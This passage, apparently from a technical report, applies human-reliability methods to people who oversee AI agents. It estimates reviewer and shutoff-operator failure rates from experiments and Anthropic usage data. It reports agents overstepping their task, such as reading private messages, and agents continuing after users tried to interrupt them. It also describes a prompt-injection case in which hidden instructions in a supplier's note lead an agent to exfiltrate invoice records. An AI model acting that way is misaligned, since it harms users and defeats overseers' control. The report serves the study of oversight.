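IDHEAS-ECA divides the person's work into detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates how likely each of these is to fail, combines the results into one probability, Pc, and calculates separately the probability Pt that the person runs out of time. Then

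human error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

The separate time term suits a shutoff well. For the gaps in weekend cover described earlier, Pt is 0.1. If 0.118 is a reasonable estimate of Pc, the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.882 × 0.9, or about 0.21, and nearly half of the operator's failures would come from those gaps.

Both methods estimate how often a person fails to act when needed. The company also needs to know how often the operator shuts off an agent that is working properly. Gaube and colleagues' account of effective oversight includes the risks that human intervention introduces, so an analyst should treat these false stops as a separate failure scenario with its own frequency and consequences.

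### The evidence behind the numbers

Most of SPAR-H's multipliers go back to THERP, a handbook of human error rates that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983, relying heavily on expert judgement. SPAR-H's manual didn't explain the multipliers clearly, so Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to do so. The documents also disagree in places. In the manual, a procedure that helps operators diagnose a fault halves the error probability, but Whaley and colleagues describe the reduction as tenfold.

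Error probabilities in SPAR-H format are not always calculated with SPAR-H. The NRC's standard plant models, for example, list average error probabilities in this format, but the values came from reviews by Idaho National Laboratory, which develops the models.

IDHEAS-ECA has a better foundation because its developers gathered data from many sources, including crews in reactor simulators, but the data still leave a lot of room for judgement. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) takes error probability ranges for 15 conditions from the IDHEAS data. The range is 0.014 to 0.17 for an unfamiliar situation and about 0.06 to 0.35 for time pressure and stress. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

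Benchmark studies have tested how closely analysts' estimates agree. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams using different methods predicted how 14 crews would handle emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Their estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a later US study, several teams used the same method, but their estimates still varied, partly because they judged the crews' situation differently.

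Simulator studies cannot verify very low failure rates either. If all 14 crews in a study succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Such a study can show that a task is much harder than analysts expected, but it cannot confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

For the server company, a tenfold range centred on 0.118 would run from about 0.04 to 0.37. The expected loss from the slow scenario would then be between $75,000 and $750,000 a year. That range is too wide to help the company choose between two similar operators.

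### When one human failure leads to another

The server company assumes that the shutoff fails 10% of the time even after the reviewer has approved a bad command. This is plausible if the reviewer and the operator are different people with different information. It is less plausible if one employee does both jobs, because that employee would have to notice a mistake they had just made.

THERP has five formulas, one for each level of dependence, for the probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed. In the table, N is the shutoff's usual failure probability, 0.1. The frequencies assume, as before, that one slow error a year gets past the filter and that the reviewer approves 20% of such errors.

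| Dependence | Formula | Shutoff failure after a wrong approval | Losses per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.020 | $0.20 million |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.029 | $0.29 million |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.046 | $0.46 million |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | $1.1 million |
| Complete | 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | $2.0 million |

With high dependence, the company should expect a loss about once in nine years instead of once in 50. The shutoff prevents only $0.9 million a year in losses, half as much as before. The fast scenario doesn't change, because the shutoff already received no credit there.

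Each formula assumes that the first failure makes the second certain in a fixed share of cases, and that the person fails at the usual rate in the rest. The share is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. This fixed share limits how much training can help. If better training cut the operator's usual failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the shutoff's failure probability under high dependence would drop only from 0.55 to 0.525. Giving the shutoff to a different person with a separate source of information could bring it back to 0.1.

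### Choosing the level of dependence

SPAR-H uses the same five levels. To choose one, the analyst asks whether the same person or crew performs both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether any new information arrives between them. Whaley and colleagues warn against applying these questions mechanically. They consider two failures dependent when a single wrong belief about the situation causes both.

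An employee who has approved a command as routine cleanup may explain away the first warning on the dashboard as a side effect of the cleanup. The NRC lists several reasons to expect this kind of dependence between errors, including misleading feedback, distrust of the instruments, and several actions that rely on the same cues. It also lists what can correct a wrong belief, such as a different person, a new location or a fresh cue. A change of shift might help even if a ten-minute gap does not. For the server company, an alarm based on the cloud provider's billing data would be a fresh cue, but another message from the agent would not.

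Analysts disagree about whether to assume dependence by default. THERP treats dependence as normal and requires the analyst to justify independence, but it deals with small steps such as turning a switch. Whaley and colleagues argue that whole tasks are usually independent and that the analyst should justify dependence. With AI agents, THERP's default is safer whenever both people rely on what the agent reports.

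The same problem makes a second reviewer less effective. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad commands independently, 4% get past both. Under high dependence, the second reviewer misses 60% of the bad commands that the first approved, so 12% get past both. The company pays for twice as much reviewing but removes less than half of the errors left by the first reviewer. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely when a checker works alongside a trusted colleague and doesn't use a form. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would probably help.

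### Floors on very small probabilities

Multiplying several human error probabilities can produce unrealistically low figures. The NRC recommends a minimum of 10⁻⁵ for a single human failure, and analysts need a documented reason to go lower. Whaley and colleagues explain this minimum by comparing it with the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties, which is about one per million hours. When an estimated error probability is near one in a million, events the analyst left out, such as the operator collapsing, become as likely as the errors in the calculation.

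NRC guidance also suggests 10⁻⁵ as the lowest joint probability for several human failures in one scenario. This minimum is meant to make analysts think about dependence between the failures, so a lower figure is acceptable if they can show that there is little or none. Inspectors are told to consult a human reliability specialist before using one.

The server company's estimate is far above the floor, since its two human safeguards fail together at least 2% of the time. Suppose instead that a company requires six approvals, each with a failure probability of 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁶, which the floor raises to 10⁻⁵. But if each approval has high dependence on the one before, the probability that all six fail is 0.1 × 0.55⁵, or about 0.005. The floor cannot replace an analysis of dependence, because it raises the estimate by a factor of only 10 when the estimate is too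 low by a factor of about 5,000.

The minimum failure probability assumed for AI oversight may need to be higher. If a software fault approves every command automatically for one hour a year, a bad command that arrives at a random time has at least about a 1 in 9,000 chance of going through, however reliable the reviewers are.

### A case study from process safety

Wen compared two ways of calculating the joint failure of people and automatic controls. The "AI" in the study is mostly conventional automation, not a language model. The study examines a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure control failed. Four layers of protection are meant to prevent a pressure deviation from causing an accident: the ordinary control system, an operator who responds to an alarm, an automatic safety system and a manual shutdown.

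In the layers of protection analysis, Wen assumed that a deviation always exists and gave the four layers failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to 10⁻⁷.

Wen then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on its causes. This version included ten kinds of technical failure and 15 conditions that affect people. For example, the chance of sensor failure ranged from 10.5% to 21.5%, and the chance of error due to mental fatigue ranged from 20% to 30%. Experts judged how the causes combined. Noise alone had a 2.1% chance of causing an error and heat alone had a 10% chance, but the two together made an error certain.

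| Method | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Layers of protection analysis | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayesian network, lowest inputs | 7.62 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bayesian network, highest inputs | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ |

The network's results are 76 to 1,100 times higher than the layers of protection result. Different inputs explain part of the gap, but dependence could explain a lot of it. If the same operator answers the alarm and performs the manual shutdown, high dependence raises the shutdown's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.505. The layers of protection result then rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the network's lower figure.

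Wen also compares these results with a probability of 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ for the same process without human action, and concludes that people greatly reduce the risk. That baseline is unreliable. In the table behind it, the valve with the highest failure rate has the lowest yearly probability of failure. The listed probabilities match each component's chance of surviving the year, not of failing. The study therefore shows how much the choice of method matters, but it does not measure how much people contribute.

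### Do human and AI checks multiply?

AI systems can also check for hazards alongside people. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI checker can be valuable even if it is too inaccurate to work alone. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered models unsafe because they found no more than 70% of hazards. Suppose a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, adding the AI system reduces the share of hazards missed from 20% to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. For a tired person who finds 50%, it reduces the share from 50% to 15%, so the AI system helps more when the person performs worse.

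Radpour expects unrelated misses because AI systems don't get tired or grow used to bad practice. That is a good reason to expect human and AI errors to differ somewhat, but it doesn't show that they are independent. A person and an AI system may both miss a hazard because the description omits it or because it looks like something harmless. The table keeps the same two accuracies and changes only how the misses are related.

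| Relationship between the misses | Hazards that get past both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 6% |
| High dependence, using THERP's formula | 13% |
| The AI system misses everything the person misses | 20% |
| The person checks only what the AI system flags | At least 30% |

In the third row, the AI system adds nothing, and in the fourth, the person would do better without it. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, particularly when people defer to wrong AI output, but maintains that an AI system in an advisory role will make largely uncorrelated errors. Radpour gives no measurement of that correlation, but cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a substantial benefit that still left more than half of the errors.

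Radpour treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience compared with missed hazards. This is usually right for a single alarm, but Whaley and colleagues note that frequent nuisance alarms can cause operators to overlook important ones. An AI checker that raises many false alarms may therefore lower the person's detection rate.

A company can measure how often the reviewer and the AI checker miss the same commands by planting harmless test commands and recording which ones each misses. If the reviewer misses 20 out of 100, the checker misses 30 and both miss 15, the checker missed 75% of the commands that the reviewer missed. The joint miss rate is 15%, not the 6% that comes from multiplying the two separate rates. For the same reason, the server company should measure its reviewer on commands that have already passed the filter, since these are likely to be harder to spot than bad commands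 in general.

### Whether the methods carry over to people who supervise AI

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project, Bye (2026) argues that most modern human reliability methods "can still be used" because they start from the person's role, not from the technology. A person who monitors an AI system may fail in much the same ways as one who monitors older automation. Bye has no test results to support this argument. Bye also asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only watching, and whether a generation that has only reviewed work and never done it will have the skills to review it.

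The argument is more convincing for the shutoff than for the sign-off, because the shutoff operator responds to an alarm much as a reactor operator does. Applying SPAR-H's unadjusted base of 0.01 to the sign-off would imply that the reviewer misses only one bad command in a hundred. Measured detection rates are a better starting point.

AI agents also change the person's workload in ways that are hard to predict from the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. An update that barely changes an agent's accuracy could therefore give its reviewers a third more work, and the analyst would then have to reconsider the stress factor.

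No published study seems to have compared SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA predictions with the actual performance of people supervising AI agents. Until one does, a company can use the methods to find weak points, such as the vague procedure in the example, and replace the estimated probability with its own data as soon as possible. Suppose the analyst gives the estimate of 0.118 as much weight as four drills, and the operator then fails four of 20 realistic drills. The combined estimate is

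(4 × 0.118 + 4) ÷ (4 + 20) = 0.19.

After only 20 drills, the estimate depends mostly on how the company's own operator performed. The choice of four is a judgement, but it matters less with every drill. Starting from 0.021 instead of 0.118 would give an estimate of 0.17.

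## Experiments on people supervising AI

Researchers can measure how often people catch an AI system's errors by planting known errors in its work. The share that people miss estimates the probability of failure on demand. If people miss 25 of 100 planted errors, the estimate is 0.25, which is two and a half times the 0.1 that chemical engineers usually assume for an operator who answers an alarm. The false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that people reject, also matters, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but prevent the agent from getting anything done.

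### Automation bias in courts and hospitals

Most early experiments tested people who received a machine's advice and then made the decision themselves. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online volunteers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

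Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, these figures were 82% and 45.5%. The probability of failure when the suggestion was wrong was therefore 0.80 for the least experienced and 0.55 for the most experienced. The wrong suggestions did not cause all these failures, because both groups misjudged about a fifth of the images even when the suggestion was right.

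Studies of newer AI systems have found similar rates. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, which gives a probability of failure of 0.56, and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. The detection rate rose from 29% when the AI's rating was two points off to 55% when it was four points off.

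Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. About 0.12 of the problem remained (7.8 ÷ 63.6), which is close to 0.1. The task was probably easier because most notes contained a serious error, so reviewers had good reason to expect one.

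### Approving an agent's next action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the server company's sign-off. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so to see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the request with what the agent did several steps earlier.

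Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe and half legitimate. The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four displays, so each group judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Probability of failure | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 0.55 | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
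| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 | 0.43 | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 0.33 | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 29 of 120 | 0.24 | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were like the invoice example, and people with the shortest display could recognise them only by guessing. That display failed at the signal step, before the volunteer's attention or judgement could matter. Rearranging the same facts reduced failures by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

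Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on more ordinary decisions. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's private messages. In the group that had to approve or block each action, 34 people faced 238 requests for unwanted actions and approved 96, so the probability of failure was 96 ÷ 238 = 0.40. They completed 94.1% of the necessary actions and wrongly blocked about 6%.

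Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a participant may have been happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight. Thirty of the 34 participants approved that call, and excluding it reduces the probability of failure to 66 ÷ 204 = 0.32. Participants were least likely to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. Seven of the 34 approved that post, a probability of failure of 0.21. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each.

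### Checking finished work

Developers often let a coding agent finish a task and then check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code with an obvious fault for two, and code with a hidden fault for two. An automatic check caught the obvious faults but not the hidden ones. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

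The participants failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 of 71 usable cases, a failure probability of 0.61. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The main measure was whether a planted fault ended up fixed, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

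In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company checked answers from an agent that searched the web to answer questions. Each employee checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They checked four answers with a standard record of the agent's steps and four with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

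The published averages imply 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard record and 37 out of 48 with the new display. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, a failure probability of 0.46. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because false alarms fell from two in 24 to none.

### Taking over a system that is already running

An operator with a shutoff has a different job from these reviewers, because the system keeps running unless the operator acts. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where a user pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, where the user controls the task directly.

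No published experiment seems to have measured how often people stop a running AI agent before a deadline. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closest. In that study, people completed eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator agent perform eight others on websites with manipulative designs, such as layouts that steer users into giving away personal data. Skipping the playback counted as an objection and letting it continue counted as approval, so a distracted person approved by default. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing an agent in this way helps people avoid manipulative designs but also narrows their attention and increases their mental workload.

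*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds. These appear to measure how long people spent intervening, not how quickly they noticed a problem, so an analyst cannot use them as detection or decision times. The study also found that users had to watch the agent continuously to step in.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) measured how often drivers under time pressure failed to prevent a crash while supervising a highly reliable but imperfect automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car approached a large bag or a stationary car and did not avoid it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some of them what the car could not do. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, a failure probability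 of 0.28.

The drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so they failed at the judgement step. An operator may likewise watch an agent do something odd and assume it will correct itself. The analogy is closest for an operator who only watches a dashboard. A rescue would be more likely if a loud alarm alerted the operator that the agent needed help, or if the error was slow enough to leave hours to respond. However, the operator's evidence would be harder to interpret than an object in the road.

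A person may quickly decide to stop an AI agent and still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving AI agents, describes cases in which the agent carried on after users tried to interrupt it. The driving experiment did not test this kind of failure because the brakes worked.

### How far the results are from 0.1

| Experiment | What people had to do | How often errors occurred | Errors missed | Probability of failure | Multiple of 0.1 |
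|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | Approve an agent's requests | 1 request in 2 | 29 of 120 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Victor and colleagues | Take over from an automated car | Once, after about 30 minutes | 21 of 76 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | Approve an agent's requests | 7 requests in 18 | 96 of 238 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Check an agent's answers | 1 answer in 2 | 11 of 24 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
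| Hossain and colleagues, shortest display | Approve an agent's requests | 1 request in 2 | 66 of 120 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden faults | Check an agent's code | 2 tasks in 6 | 43 of 71 | 0.61 | 6.1 |

None of these groups had a failure rate close to 0.1, and small samples don't explain the gap. If the 24 judgements in the smallest study were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure would be about 0.26 to 0.67. For Hossain and colleagues' best display, the interval is about 0.17 to 0.33. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each person made several decisions.

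The server company's assumed failure probability of 0.2 for its reviewer looks slightly optimistic compared with these results. Every scenario in that example passes through the reviewer, so the expected yearly loss is $2 million times the reviewer's failure probability. Replacing 0.2 with 0.24 raises the loss from $0.4 million to $0.48 million, and if the reviewer performed like the people with the shortest display, it would be $1.1 million. If the operator instead failed as often as the drivers did, the slow scenario would cost $0.55 million a year, up from $0.2 million.

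### Do better explanations help?

Researchers have tested better displays more directly on AI agents than any other remedy, with mixed results. Hossain and colleagues cut the failure rate from 0.55 to 0.24, but participants took longer to decide and refused more legitimate requests. The time per decision rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, which would add about 56 minutes a day for a reviewer who handles 200 commands.

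The volunteers in that experiment always saw a correct statement of the consequence. In real use, software has to work out the consequence first, and Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. Suppose that people miss 24.2% of the violations the software detects and, when it detects nothing, do no better than with the shortest display. Then the overall probability of failure is

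0.892 × 0.242 + 0.108 × 0.55 = 0.28.

Letting the software block actions by itself was more effective. For one agent, the software, rather than the reviewer, reduced the share of tests that ended in a real violation from 43.3% to 5.0%, about 0.12 of the original rate.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an explanation can also make a missed error harder to correct later. With the new display, people took 230 seconds to find an error instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The display marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent claimed to have completed it, even falsely. In an earlier test with 12 people, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of that process and 65% with a checklist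 of requirements, although the two displays came with different questions.

Explanations seem to be useful when they give the reviewer facts to compare with the original instructions. A description of the agent's reasoning can make a wrong result more convincing, particularly if the agent wrote the description.

### Do delays and fewer prompts help?

A forced delay is meant to make people think before they approve. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this with AI advice, including making people wait before the advice appeared and having them decide first without it. Overall, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company's reviewers might look for ways around the delay.

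In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. This difference is weaker evidence for making reviewers wait than it first appears, because part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault, and careful people may both take longer and find more. Making a careless reviewer wait five minutes would not necessarily have the same effect.

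Yan tested two ways of interrupting people less often. In one group, an AI model approved eight routine actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. This cut the average time from 142 to 120 seconds, but people approved 142 of the 308 unwanted actions, a failure probability of 0.46. The group that saw every action had a failure probability of 0.40, and the difference could be due to chance. A flag that only selects which commands a reviewer sees may therefore do little to help the reviewer detect unwanted ones. The prompts in this group described the action but gave no reason for the extra check, and adding one might help.

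Another group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they saw, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In total, 148 of 245 unwanted actions went ahead, a failure probability of 0.60. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomisation, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. But the "never" rules stopped all 31 unwanted actions they covered, without relying on anyone's attention during the day.

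### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer who can veto commands stops some of the bad ones that the first reviewer misses, although the gain is smaller if the two tend to miss the same ones. A second veto also blocks more legitimate requests. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, each reviewer would refuse 14.2% of legitimate requests, so two reviewers deciding independently would together refuse 1 − 0.858² = 26%.

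Majority voting, by contrast, can increase the number of misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote among seven people missed more.

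The reason is that a majority amplifies whatever most of its members tend to do. If each of three people independently has a 0.489 chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them do is

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.484.

The miss rate rises slightly, from 51.1% to 51.6%, and it keeps rising as more people join. In most of the other conditions, where individuals were right more often than wrong, voting reduced errors. A company should therefore let one objection stop a rare and dangerous command, at least until someone has looked into it.

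### Do planted errors help?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues tried to counter it in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. The researchers mixed in test images with known answers and gave people feedback on them. In every group, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed them than when only 20% did. Adding more positive examples also tends to produce more false alarms, because it makes people more willing to say yes.

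A company could plant harmless test commands in a reviewer's queue for the same purpose. If one real command in 100 is bad, the company would have to plant 24 test commands for every 100 real ones to bring the share of bad commands up to 20%, since (1 + 24) ÷ (100 + 24) = 0.20. At 33 seconds each, the reviewer would spend about 13 minutes on the test commands. Whether fewer would work almost as well is an open question.

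*Looks Fine to Me* gives a reason to plant errors often. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that the extra caution prompted by an obvious fault wears off quickly, although those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the difference is unreliable. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants' failure rate on hidden faults fell from 72% (26 of 36) to 49% (17 of 35) after they saw how their first three programs had really performed, though some of that improvement may be due to practice.

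### How the experiments differ from real supervision

Unsafe or wrong outputs made up 39% to 67% of the cases in the agent experiments, far more than a company would tolerate in practice, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. If only one command in 1,000 were bad, the prevalence effect would probably raise the failure rate.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions like these, gives a rough idea of how much. The model assumes that each request raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses it if the suspicion passes a threshold. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, people refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds, the two averages are about 1.77 standard deviations apart. A reviewer with the same threshold and 200 legitimate requests a day would refuse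 about 28 of them, and colleagues would soon complain. If the reviewer then raised the threshold enough to refuse only 2% of legitimate requests, the threshold would be 2.05 standard deviations above the average legitimate request and 0.28 above the average unsafe one. The reviewer would then miss about 61% of unsafe requests, up from 24%, while being just as good at telling the two kinds apart.

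Short sessions probably make people look better too. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes on average and Hossain and colleagues' took about 20, so they had little time to get bored or start approving things out of habit. But they were using unfamiliar displays, and a regular reviewer would learn where to look. Participants who know researchers are testing their judgement may also pay closer attention than they would at work.

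Low stakes may have had the opposite effect in the agent experiments. Participants lost no real data or money by approving a bad request, so they may have been less careful than an employee whose mistake could delete a customer database. Most of them also didn't know the systems as an employee would, and they were judging requests on behalf of an imaginary user. But higher stakes don't guarantee good performance. Drivers on the test track faced a collision with an object they could see, and more than a quarter of them still hit it.

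A company's own result will also depend heavily on which errors it tests. Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately planted faults that passed an automatic check, so their failure rate is too high for errors in general, but it may be about right for a reviewer who sees only the commands that a filter has already let through. Even within their study, the failure rate ranged from 25% on one task to 92% on another.

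These effects are too uncertain to combine into a single correction. A company that tests its own reviewers avoids most of them, because the reviewers work with familiar systems over normal shifts. The effect of error frequency is harder to avoid, because every planted error makes errors more common. If the company plants many test commands to keep its reviewers alert, the failure rate it measures will apply only while it keeps planting them.

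## Records of AI systems in use

The two main kinds of records of AI systems in use are usage data from companies that supply AI agents and timelines of incidents in which an AI system caused harm. These records are valuable because they cover people working on their own projects, over months, with real losses at stake. But unlike in an experiment with planted errors, nobody knows in advance which of an agent's actions are wrong, so a company can count the requests its reviewers refused but not how many they should have refused.

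### How often people approve an agent's requests

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, works on a developer's computer and, in manual mode, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may simply prefer another approach, but users evidently review plans more critically than single commands.

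Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by habit. That may be right, but the approval rate cannot prove it, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Write b for the share of requests that are dangerous, m for the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer approves (the miss rate), and r for the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − r).

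An analyst cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is catching dangerous requests. If a reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 requests, the 30 refusals could include every dangerous request or none of them.

| Dangerous requests in 1,000 | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1 |

The approval rate implies a minimum number of wrongly approved requests only when dangerous requests outnumber refusals, and few companies would keep using an agent that made so many dangerous requests. A rise in the rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have made fewer dangerous requests, or users may have refused fewer safe ones or approved more dangerous ones.

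To find the miss rate, a company has to check the requests its reviewers approved. Suppose an expert later checks all 1,000 requests and finds six dangerous ones among the refusals and four among the approvals. The reviewer missed four of the ten dangerous requests, a miss rate of 0.4. If the expert had checked only the refusals, the reviewer would have appeared to catch everything.

### One dangerous command among many

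To measure the miss rate for its own permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

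Only 143 testers refused the command, so the probability of failure was 910 ÷ 1,053 = 0.86. It was about 0.83 early in a session and 0.95 after 50 or more prompts. The overall figure is higher than all the main results from the earlier experiments, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. Bad cases were also much rarer than in most of those experiments. There was one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

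Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic check that can replace the prompts. The published totals imply the following overlap.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so a person who saw only what the check let through would have had a failure probability of about 0.95. The server company's reviewer also sees only the commands that an automatic filter lets through. With a failure probability of 0.95 instead of 0.2, the reviewer's sign-off would prevent about $0.1 million in losses a year instead of $1.6 million.

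As in the earlier experiments, low stakes may have made the testers less careful than an employee protecting a live database. Anthropic also published the result to justify a commercial decision. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. No outside group appears to have repeated the test.

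The automatic check did less well on real cases. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17%. These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the check.

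### Approvals that people switch off

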